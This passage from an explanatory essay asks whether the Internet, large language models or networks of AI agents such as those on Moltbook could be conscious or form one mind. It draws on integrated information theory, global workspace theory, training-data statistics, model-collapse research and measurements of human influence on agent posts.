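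A camera's sensor chip with a million photodiodes can record 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with about 300,000 digits. If being able to record many patterns were enough for consciousness, the camera would be extremely conscious. But each photodiode responds to the light that falls on it and has no effect on the others. You could cut the chip into a million pieces and each would still work, whereas cutting up a brain would stop it from working.

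The theory's measure of integrated information, Φ, is meant to capture this difference. In his contribution to the special report by Zorpette and Horgan, Tononi gives a photodiode a Φ of 1 bit and the whole sensor chip a Φ of 0.

Some facts about the brain fit the theory well. The cerebellum has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but people who lose most of it remain conscious. Tononi and Koch attribute this to its structure of small modules that work largely independently. They also cite experiments in which researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response. The response spreads widely and varies from place to place in conscious people, but stays local or becomes uniform in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. This is useful evidence that integration matters, but the researchers measured the complexity of the response rather than Φ, and other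 theories could also explain the result.

### A calculation with two nodes

A simplified measure shows how a connection can produce integration. Take two nodes, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. At the start all four combinations are equally likely, so it takes 2 bits of information, the answers to two yes-or-no questions, to identify the right one. After one step, calculate how much the new state of the pair reveals about its old state, and how much each node's new state reveals about that node's own old state. Then subtract:

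measure = information from the pair − (information from A + information from B)

Suppose two nodes, A and B, each copy the other's last state. If the pair is now 01, it must have been 10, so its current state gives 2 bits of information about its previous state. But A's current state is B's last state, so it gives no information about A's own past, and the same is true of B. The measure is the difference, 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

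If each node copies itself instead, the pair still reveals 2 bits, but each node reveals 1 bit on its own, so the measure is 2 − 2 = 0. The nodes are separate systems, like the camera's photodiodes.

| Rule | Pair | A alone | B alone | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each node copies the other | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each node copies itself | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| B copies A, and a coin toss sets A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

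This whole-minus-sum measure is not the theory's current definition of Φ. In the coin-toss case, where A affects B but B never affects A, the simplified measure gives 1, but Φ is 0 because the theory now requires every part of a conscious system both to affect the rest and to be affected by it. To calculate Φ, researchers find the cut through the system that makes the least difference, then measure how much that cut changes the ways in which the system's present state constrains its past and future.

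### Applying the theory to the Internet

Φ depends on how a system's parts affect one another now, so the Internet's lack of a learning rule does not by itself rule out experience.

In *A Test for Consciousness*, a 2011 Scientific American article, Koch and Tononi expected that computers with sufficiently complex connections would reach high levels of integrated information. Koch went further in a 2013 interview with *Wired*, saying that under his version of panpsychism it feels like something to be the Internet, and that it would no longer feel like anything if the Internet went down. He also pointed out that computers on the Internet exchange packets only now and then, while the parts of a brain are connected all the time, which counts against the Internet having a rich experience.

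By 2014 he and Tononi were more cautious. They imagined an Internet in which every computer signals whether it is on or off, and the number of "on" signals each computer receives affects how likely it is to be on. They thought engineers could in principle arrange such a network to have a high Φ, but that the real Internet certainly doesn't work this way. The imaginary network might be conscious under the theory, but it would be useless, since it wouldn't deliver email or answer questions.

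In their 2015 paper, Tononi and Koch concluded that ordinary digital computers would experience next to nothing, even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain. They argued that consciousness depends on the hardware's physical connections, and that simulating a brain does not give a computer the brain's connections, just as simulating a star does not bend space around the computer. A logic gate on a chip is typically connected to only a few others, while a neuron has thousands of connections. They therefore suspected, though nobody has done the calculation, that a computer would break down into many tiny systems, each with a very low Φ. This is compatible with the 2011 article, because somebody could still build a machine with different wiring. But it counts against a conscious Internet, since the links between computers are much sparser than the links inside them.

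Adding the users does not help the case for a conscious Internet, because of the theory's exclusion rule. Where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Two people in conversation affect each other, so together they have a Φ above zero, but each brain has a far higher one. Under the theory, each person is therefore conscious but the pair is not. In one of the paper's worked examples, five small systems have a Φ of 0.19 each and the larger system they form has only 0.03, so the larger system is not conscious.

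Tononi and Koch accept that if engineers connected two brains so closely that the pair had a higher Φ than either brain, both people's minds would disappear and one new mind would replace them. The same would apply to the Internet Scenario, in which the users are part of the being. If the theory is right, anyone who is conscious while browsing can conclude that their brain is not part of a larger conscious network. A network made only of machines would not overlap with anybody's brain, so only the low integration of its hardware counts against its being conscious.

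### The United States as a conscious being

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the exclusion rule leads to absurd results. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), he describes a national election with so many ballot questions that the electorate's integration slowly approaches that of a single brain. Under the rule, one more postal vote could then make every voter unconscious at once, although they would all keep talking and behaving as before. He also finds it odd to reject group consciousness as absurd while granting a little consciousness to a photodiode.

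Tononi and Koch have a partial answer. They would expect one mind to split suddenly into two if a surgeon gradually reduced the traffic between the two halves of a brain, and patients who have had the halves disconnected do show signs of having two minds. That makes a sudden change less strange, but it is not evidence that a mind can split without any effect on behaviour.

Schwitzgebel's own argument is about what a materialist should believe. It runs as follows:

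1. Materialism is true, so people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised.
2. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness does not require language or much intelligence.
3. Aliens who behaved much like people would be conscious even if their bodies worked very differently, so it does not require neurons.
4. Some of these aliens could have bodies in scattered pieces, or bodies made of smaller animals, so it does not require one continuous body.
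5. The United States has the kinds of organisation that materialists think make brains conscious, and has at least as much of them as a rabbit.
6. Therefore the United States is probably conscious, over and above the people in it.

To support the fourth premise, Schwitzgebel invents two species. One is a squid whose thousand detachable limbs contain most of its brain and communicate by light signals. The other looks like a woolly mammoth but has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons. It loves Shakespeare, although no individual insect knows who he was. If such animals wrote and argued as people do, denying that they were conscious would look like prejudice.

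He begins his defense of the fifth premise with quantity. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people with 10^8 light-sensitive cells in each eye. If one three-hundredth of what those cells receive comes from other people, that also makes 10^14 connections. He admits that quantity is not enough, since a huge download would not be conscious. But the country also pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself. For example, its army goes around mountains, and its census counts its people.

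Materialists can resist this conclusion in several ways. David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities come mostly from individual people's abilities and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel replied that a rabbit may spot a snake in much the same way, because one part of its brain may do most of the processing and pass on the result. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposed that a group is not conscious if it can function only because some of its members consciously think about the group. This would rule out a country, because its soldiers and officials have to think about it, but not the mammoth, because its insects do not. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objected, among other things, that this principle looks ad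 hoc.

The argument does not carry over well to the Internet. The first four premises are the same, and they remove several easy reasons for dismissing a conscious network. The fifth is much weaker, because a country has an army, a foreign policy and a budget, while the Internet as a whole does little more than keep its traffic moving. Chalmers's objection is also stronger here, because the Internet's designers deliberately left the difficult work to the computers and people at its ends.

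The Internet together with all its users is nearly all of humanity, and Schwitzgebel suspects that humanity as a whole may lack the rich behaviour he finds in a country. He leaves open whether a country's computers are part of its body or its surroundings. A materialist who accepts his conclusion could therefore see the American part of the Internet as something like the country's nerves. The network would then be part of a conscious being without being conscious itself.

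Schwitzgebel, who thanks Vinge for discussing the subject with him, does not claim to be sure what the argument shows. He thinks it may be a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to find better criteria for consciousness, or a reason to distrust universal theories of mind. It works best as a challenge, because he has shown how hard it is to find criteria that exclude countries without also excluding creatures most people would want to include.

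### What a global workspace would require

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed it into an account of the brain. In this theory, many specialised brain processes, such as recognising faces or planning movements, work in parallel without consciousness. They compete for access to a workspace that can hold very little at once. The winning content becomes available to all the other processes, and this availability makes it conscious. When a driver notices a child in the road, the same information can guide her foot, her voice and her memory of the event.

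A conscious Internet would need three things under this theory:

- **Specialists:** many separate processes, each good at some task. The Internet has these in abundance.
- **A bottleneck:** a small shared space for which they all compete. The Internet lacks one, because billions of packets can travel at the same time, and two messages compete only if they need the same link.
- **A broadcast:** a way to make the winning content available to every specialist, which then uses it. The Internet sends most packets to a single address.

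A video that everyone is watching is the nearest equivalent, but people see it at different times, and most of the network is doing other work. The comparison works somewhat better if the users are included. Schwitzgebel notes that people and groups do much of a country's thinking separately and then compete for public attention, which at a very abstract level resembles a workspace. News can redirect a whole country's efforts, but it redirects the world's far less reliably, because different countries often pay attention to different things.

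Programmers could build a workspace in software and run it over the Internet. Under workspace theory, this system might be conscious if it organised information in the right way. Under integrated information theory, the software would make little difference because only the physical connections count. *Proust among the Machines* (Koch, 2019) draws this contrast for machines in general. Either way, the candidate for consciousness would be that particular system, not the Internet as a whole.

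### The dispute over integrated information

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued on his blog that integrated information theory gives absurd answers. A simple version of his objection uses a square grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. Cutting a grid in half means cutting every connection along the line, so a grid 1,000 gates wide loses about ten times as many connections as one 100 gates wide. Φ, the theory's measure of consciousness, should therefore keep rising as the grid grows. By that measure, a big enough grid would be more conscious than any person, even if it only repeated a trivial calculation.

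Tononi accepted the conclusion. He replied that intuitions about grids are a poor guide, and that parts of the visual cortex are rather like grids. He argued that someone staring at a blank wall experiences an expanse of space without thinking about anything. Aaronson answered that a theory has to get the clearest cases right before anyone should trust it on the others, and that a grid of gates is clearly not conscious. Aaronson's argument is stronger. Intuitions may be wrong, but Tononi's own starting point is what people find obvious about their experience, and the person looking at the blank wall still has a whole brain.

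The digital Gaia's field of localizers, each exchanging signals with its neighbours, is much more like Aaronson's grid than the Internet is. If the theory is right, and if the nodes rather than their transistors are the units that count, the digital Gaia would have a better chance of being conscious than the Internet, even if it were not intelligent.

In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that experiments had tested only some of its predictions, not its central claims. Others, including Chalmers, thought the theory had serious problems but that calling it pseudoscience went much too far. The critics restated their case in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and Tononi and colleagues defended the theory in the same journal.

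Tononi and Koch had already replied to the complaint about testing. They proposed to test the theory first on healthy adults, who can report what they experience, and then extend it step by step to patients, animals and machines. This is a reasonable method, so "pseudoscience" is the wrong word. But the Internet is very different from a human brain, so success with human brains would give only modest support to a conclusion about the Internet.

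The largest direct test so far appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. Supporters of integrated information theory and of global workspace theory agreed on predictions that would distinguish the two theories. The researchers then showed faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols to 256 people while recording their brain activity with three methods.

The results matched only some of each theory's predictions. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this lasting synchrony. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when the image disappeared, and they mostly did not find that either. They did find information about the images at the back of the brain for as long as the images lasted, as integrated information theory predicted,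 and some information at the front, as workspace theory predicted. We can conclude little about the Internet from these results, because the predictions concerned places in the human brain and nobody calculated Φ.

Calculating it exactly for the Internet is infeasible, because the calculation has to compare ways of dividing the network into two groups to find the weakest link. Even the 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can be divided in about 4 × 10^90 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers could instead disturb the network at one point and record how the rest responds, similar to using the magnetic pulse on a brain. When a computer sends a request to a server, the server usually replies and most of the network is unaffected. If the comparison with brains is meaningful, that response is more like a cortex in deep sleep than one that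 is awake.

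## Are language models trained on web text a version of the Internet waking up?

Large language models are much better candidates for the Internet's mind than its cables and routers are. Companies train them mostly on text that Internet users wrote, and the models can hold a conversation about almost anything those users discussed. But they came from AI research and can run without the network, so they fit the first of Vinge's four routes better than the Internet Scenario.

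### From web pages to training text

A crawler is a program that saves a web page and then follows its links to find more. The non-profit Common Crawl runs one and publishes what it collects. It completes a new snapshot of the web about once a month, according to Pew Research Center. It probably misses many pages behind paywalls and logins.

Much of what a crawler saves is useless for training. Engineers strip out menus and advertisements, sort the pages by language and discard junk, such as pages that repeat one line over and over. They also remove duplicates, because hundreds of sites may carry the same news agency story. One method cuts each page into short overlapping phrases and measures how many of them two pages share:

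similarity = phrases on both pages / phrases on either page

If two pages have 1,000 different phrases each and share 900, they have 1,100 different phrases in total, so their similarity is 900/1,100, or about 0.82. For FineWeb, a large public training set from 2024, the goal was to remove copies with a similarity above 0.75. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so the software compared short numerical summaries of the pages instead.

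Another program then cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and gives each kind of token a number. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word.

Few companies publish what they trained their strongest models on, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. It trained its Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, mostly on Dolma 3, a mixture of about 5.9 trillion tokens.

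| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages from Common Crawl | 4.5 trillion | 76% |
| Scientific and other documents in PDF form | 800 billion | 14% |
| Program code | 410 billion | 7% |
| Web pages with mathematics | 150 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 34,000 years to read it all. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it released in 2020 and later developed into ChatGPT, on 300 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many. Roughly 60% of them came from Common Crawl, 22% from pages linked on Reddit, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia.

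### Guessing the next token

At each point in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average of

−log₂ p(next token given the earlier ones)

The loss for a prediction, measured in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the text reads "The boiler broke, so the room got" and the model gave the next word, "cold", a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits, because 1/4 is 1/2 multiplied by itself. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would have affected the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the model later gives "cold" a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. The loss would be zero if the model gave "cold" a probability of 1, and 16.6 bits if it gave 100,000 possible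 tokens equal probability.

Grammar alone helps a model predict the next word only up to a point. After "The capital of Peru is", grammar allows thousands of words, and a model that gives "Lima" a high probability must have learned some geography. In the middle of a worked sum, the most reliable way to predict the next figure is to do the sum. A model can therefore lower its average prediction error by acquiring abilities that nobody specified.

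### Practice after reading

A model that has only learned to continue text may answer a question with more questions, because web pages often list several in a row. Companies therefore train it further by paying people to rate its answers and adjusting it towards the ones the raters prefer. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of raters in the tens of thousands.

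A newer stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a program attempts tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained this to the podcaster Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. If a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem and three reach the correct answer, training raises the probability of every token in those three. Karpathy thinks this is a terrible method because it also rewards any wrong turns in a successful attempt, but he considers the older methods worse.

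Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers has worked well all the same. In a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy called it the major new stage of training. Models trained this way start to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back when a step fails, without being programmed to.

### The case for the comparison

Language models are trained mainly on what the network's users have written. An administrator whose mail program keeps crashing can now describe the fault to a model and get, within seconds, a fix that other administrators worked out years ago. Vinge praised the Usenet group mind for this kind of help, which no longer depends on the right person happening to read the question. Models also get around the limit on how fast people can read, because they can train on a large part of what everyone writes.

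Engineers also didn't program the models' abilities one at a time. They wrote a procedure for predicting tokens, and it produced programs that could translate, summarise and write code. A user can show a model a few examples of an unfamiliar pattern and the model can continue it, with no change to its weights. Karpathy thinks this ability "just falls out from the internet" because the internet contains so many patterns. The ability is a fair example of emergence, since no single web page has it.

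Vinge imagined researchers who were "just tweaking some parameters" when a model surprised them, and GPT-3 comes fairly close to this. It had almost the same design as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, but over a hundred times as many parameters (another name for weights). Given a few examples, it could do many tasks that GPT-2 did badly or not at all. But Vinge's researchers were working on AI, so the resemblance is to his first route rather than to the Internet waking up.

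### The case against it

Anyone with a good laptop can download the smaller Olmo 3 model, disconnect from the Internet and keep talking to it. If someone deleted every language model, the Internet would still deliver email. Neither would be possible if the model were the Internet's mind. Learning from web text doesn't make a model the Internet waking up, just as a chemist who learned everything from one library isn't the library waking up.

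Vinge's being also includes users who read, judge and reply, whereas the people who wrote a language model's training text take no active part when it answers. Some of them are dead, and many don't know that they contributed.

The training was also deliberate, whereas Vinge's Internet Scenario did not require anyone to intend the result. A company chose the text, the design and the objective, then paid for more computing than most organisations can afford. Its engineers were trying to produce a capable program, though they did not foresee all of its abilities.

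A model's weights also reflect only text from before it was trained. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi point out that the largest models cost so much to train that companies update them only at long intervals. If a fault appears in mail programs tomorrow and administrators find a fix by evening, the weights stay the same. Companies partly make up for this by letting models search the web. The results go into the context window, the text a model can draw on directly as it answers. Karpathy compares the context window to working memory, and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

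The case against the comparison is weaker when a model can search the web, because the model, the network and the people who posted the cure that afternoon then all contribute to solving the same problem. A model could therefore be one part of the being that Vinge described, though it can run without the other parts.

Finally, much of the recent improvement in language models did not come from web text. Karpathy credited most of the progress of 2025 to longer runs of reinforcement learning on models of about the same size as before. When a model's proofs are graded during this training, it learns which of its own attempts succeeded, information that no Internet user ever wrote down. As more of a model's ability comes from this training, it makes less sense to attribute that ability to the Internet.

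### A compressed copy

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, compared the chatbot to a compressed photograph. He began with a photocopier at a German construction company. To save space, the copier stored similar-looking patches of a page only once, so it labelled three rooms of different sizes on a floor plan as 14.13 square metres each. Blurred figures would have warned people of the error, but these were sharp. Chiang thought language models make up false statements for the same reason, because training discards most of the detail and the model fills the gaps with something plausible.

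A model does discard most of the detail in its training text. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 could store only 0.07 bits per token of that text, which he remembered as 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token, the text would fill about 60 terabytes and the model 140 gigabytes. That makes the text over 400 times larger than the model, while Chiang had imagined a ratio of a hundred.

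If this is all a model is, then it is an archive that is convenient to query, and the Internet has not woken up. But Chiang saw that compression and understanding are related. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a small calculator program instead of the sums. As evidence that models had not worked out such rules, he cited GPT-3, which got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, apparently because it did not carry the one. Later models can do such sums, so this evidence no longer supports him, but his explanation of why models invent facts still holds up well.

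### A social technology

In a March 2025 article in *Science*, Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Shalizi and James Evans place large models in the same family as writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people have found out. A price condenses a great deal about supply and demand into one number, which is useful even though it leaves nearly everything out. A model does something similar with text. When a job applicant asks a model for help with a cover letter, Farrell and colleagues see a relationship, through the machine, between that person and thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025) calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

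Farrell and Shalizi later responded to Vinge by name, calling it a scandal that his Singularity still shapes debate about AI. They date the real Singularity to the Industrial Revolution, when markets and bureaucracies began to coordinate people on a scale that nobody could follow. They say such institutions make humanity an "anthology intelligence", a term they borrow from the economic historian Brad DeLong.

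They criticise Vinge's first route, the superhuman machine with goals of its own. Their own view is much closer to his Internet Scenario than they seem to realise, because an anthology intelligence is humanity together with its tools, and is more capable than any person in it. They say it has existed for two centuries and that language models are its latest improvement. But if such an intelligence is enough, the scenario was fulfilled long before Vinge described it, and he predicted nothing new. The same problem arises if large trading companies count.

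The best evidence for Farrell and colleagues' view is that models do worst where their training text is least helpful. Farrell and colleagues expect this of any statistical model that aims to be right on average, and Karpathy encountered it while writing nanochat, a small program that builds a chatbot from scratch. He had written his own method for synchronizing eight chips, but the coding models kept reverting to the standard method, which is common on the Internet. The evidence against the view is that models have solved new problems, for which there was no existing answer to retrieve. Farrell and colleagues also thought that making models larger would not turn them into agents. That prediction matters less than it did in early 2025, because companies have since relied heavily on a different method, training models to complete tasks.

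### A ghost

Karpathy thinks companies are building something like ghosts. Evolution produced animals, and a newborn zebra can run within minutes because most of what it needs is already in its brain. A language model instead starts by imitating what people put on the Internet. Karpathy calls the result "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents" in an October 2025 essay quoted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*.

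Unlike Farrell and colleagues, he believes that a model trained to predict web text gains intelligence as well as knowledge, because it learns general methods for solving problems along with facts. He suspects that the facts hinder models, which rely on them too much. He would like researchers to find a way to remove most of the facts and keep the methods, which he calls the "cognitive core".

For the Internet Scenario, this implies that the network's users have produced a likeness of themselves, which is a separate being if it is a being at all. His cognitive core would also be a good test. If researchers could remove nearly everything a model retained from the web and it still reasoned well, that would suggest the web was needed to build the ability but isn't part of it. If the model could no longer reason well, Chiang and Farrell would have a much stronger case that the ability was in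 the record all along.

### Models now write much of the web

Language models have begun to change the text that later models learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that 24% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

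Most of the growth in AI text is on websites that few other sites link to. The researchers sorted websites by how many links they receive and how important the linking sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the websites of the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group. The two lowest groups, which include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for almost four fifths of the increase.

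Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found a much lower figure. It ran Open Pangram, one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues used, on 490,000 English pages. About 10% of the pages from July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. The share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so this figure may not be typical of new pages.

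Part of the gap between 10% and 24% probably comes from detection errors, which Visokay and colleagues corrected for and Pew did not. If the true share were 24%, a detector that caught 60% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 15% of all pages (0.6 × 24% + 0.01 × 76%). The samples also differ, but Pew's included only English pages, which should have raised its figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Their estimate is better for the web as a whole, though it depends on how well they measured the detection errors.

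Narrower measurements from 2025 vary just as much. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from that summer, which found AI use in about 9% of them, mostly in small local papers. They also cite the marketing firm Graphite's finding that the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply at first, then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. The AI share of all web pages can still rise, because new pages keep replacing or joining older ones that people wrote.

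### Copies of copies

Chiang warned that a web full of model output would become a blurrier version of itself, like a photocopy of a photocopy. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested how training on such output affects the models themselves. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate new text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Researchers call this degradation model collapse. It was much less severe when Shumailov's team kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

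Rare material disappears first. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions an obscure fact, and each model writes 1,000 pages that mention it at the same average rate. The chance that none of a model's pages mentions it is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, no later model can recover the fact from those pages. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk, in which each generation drifts from where the last one ended and gradually loses information about the real data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, meaning text or images that other models produced.

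Replies to the collapse experiments came within months. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that nobody deletes the old web each time a new model comes out. They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple mathematical case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the two procedures accumulate error very differently:

- **Replace the data:** each generation adds one unit of error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 units.
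- **Add to the data:** the nth generation adds at most 1/n² units, so the total is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65 however long it continues.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which engineers add only the latest model's output to the real data. This also avoids collapse if synthetic data makes up a small share of the total.

Researchers disagree about whether adding to the data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some who argue that it only delays collapse, and others who found that the error levels off even when each model trains on only a sample of the growing dataset. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that adding data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

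The real web is closer to the second procedure than the first. Companies keep old crawls, people still write, and someone usually decides whether a model's text is worth publishing. A sudden collapse into nonsense is therefore unlikely. It is more plausible that unusual facts and turns of phrase will slowly disappear. Farrell and colleagues fear this loss when they ask whether models will make culture more uniform.

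Chiang said he would stop thinking of a language model as a blurry copy if it ever wrote text good enough to train its successors. Models have at least partly passed this test, since companies now train them on a lot of synthetic data because they need more text than people supply. But this makes the models look slightly better than they are, because engineers select the best output and often check it against correct answers.

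The loop from web to model and back also gives the Internet something close to the learning rule it lacked, since what people and machines post today helps adjust the weights of later models. But a company controls every round of training, each round takes months, and training changes the model but not the network.

### The fastest of the four routes

In 2020, GPT-3 got nine out of ten five-digit sums wrong. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the human contestants won. That September, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. Models have kept improving since then.

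Contests suit language models unusually well because the problems are short and the answers are easy to check. A month after the programming final, Karpathy still thought no company could use a language model in place of an intern, since it could not remember what someone had taught it the day before. Even so, none of Vinge's other routes has advanced as fast as language models have. Brain implants have let a few paralysed people communicate, but more slowly than ordinary speech, and no biological treatment has noticeably raised human intelligence. The Internet has gained billions of users since 1993, but it has not made them read faster. Its largest contribution so far has been to supply AI researchers with trillions of words of training text.

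## Do networks of AI agents act as one mind?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps, for example to search the web, run code or edit files. Agents can also send messages to other agents, which read them far faster than people could. A network of agents doesn't exactly fit either of Vinge's definitions, because its members are mostly programs rather than people or the processors in ordinary objects. Unlike cables and routers, though, each agent can already solve problems.

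### How agents exchange messages

Two agents from different companies need a common format to work together. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 to connect agents to one another. Under Agent2Agent, each agent has an "Agent Card", a short file that lists what it can do and how to reach it. An agent arranging a conference, for example, could read the cards of several hotels' agents, pick one that handles group bookings, and send it the dates and the number of guests. The hotel's agent would reply with a price, and neither agent would need access to the other's memory.

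Agents that work for the same company often share a workspace. Several coding agents can edit the same files, and each can see what the others have done by reading the changed code. Many systems also have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results. Agents with different owners can interact on public websites, the best known of which is Moltbook.

### When a group counts as one agent

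Exchanging messages is not enough to make a group one agent, or everybody with a telephone would belong to one. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for the idea that a group such as a company can have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. Four criteria make this easier to test:

1. The members pursue a common goal, even when something else would suit some of them better.
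2. They have a shared memory, so what one member learns can change what the others do later.
3. The group gets better results than its best member would get alone with the same resources.
4. The group keeps its goal and its knowledge when new members replace old ones.

An aircraft manufacturer meets all of these criteria. A traffic jam doesn't, because it has no goal or knowledge to keep, though it can last for hours as all the cars in it leave and others replace them. A group could meet every criterion and still be less capable than a person, so these are criteria for agency, a lower bar than Vinge's superhuman being.

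### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, while people may only watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, software that prompts each of them at intervals of four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post.

Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Karpathy was also impressed, but soon changed his mind and called the site "a dumpster fire", according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were replaying science-fiction scenarios from their training data. This is plausible because web text includes many stories and discussions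 about machines that wake up, and a model trained on it could easily write such posts whether or not anything had woken up.

People also had a large part in the activity. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site's database was open to the public, so anybody could post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervened. An agent left alone posts only when OpenClaw wakes it, so the gaps between its posts should be fairly regular, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

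coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts have a standard deviation of about 0.18 times their average. For gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, the ratio is 1.3. Li classified agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the autonomous range, 54.8% were in the range for human influence, and the rest were in between.

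The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours but posts on only a quarter of those occasions, at random, its coefficient will be about 0.87, which puts it in the unclear middle group. In general, the coefficient is about √(1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent posts each time it wakes. This is below 1 for any p, so random skipping doesn't explain the 54.8%.

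Li expected two other signs of human influence, promotional language and the profiles of the agents' owners, to match the timing, but neither did. The security breach allowed a better test, because it took the site offline for 44 hours and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is what one would expect if irregular timing means an owner is at the keyboard.

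Li also looked for the origins of six phenomena that had made the site famous. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, one came from the site's own design, and the evidence on the last was mixed. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) points out that the site does not verify who is posting, so no one can be certain about any single agent. Even an agent that posts on schedule follows a person's instructions to some extent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

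Earlier research that Li cites found that about a third of messages copied viral templates. Four accounts, posting within a second of one another, produced 32% of all comments until the site took action. These accounts were certainly coordinated, but one person could have done that with a simple script.

### Little sign of a society

The agents also had little effect on one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked to. No agent stayed influential for long. The agents did not agree on which members were influential, and often named ones that did not exist.

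For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed the site for more than eight months, until 6 October 2026, and collected 4.2 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. By their figures, a discussion with ten times as many comments is nearly 13 times as wide, but its longest chain of replies is only about a quarter longer. The number of agents active each week fell from around 124,000 during the launch to less than a tenth of that.

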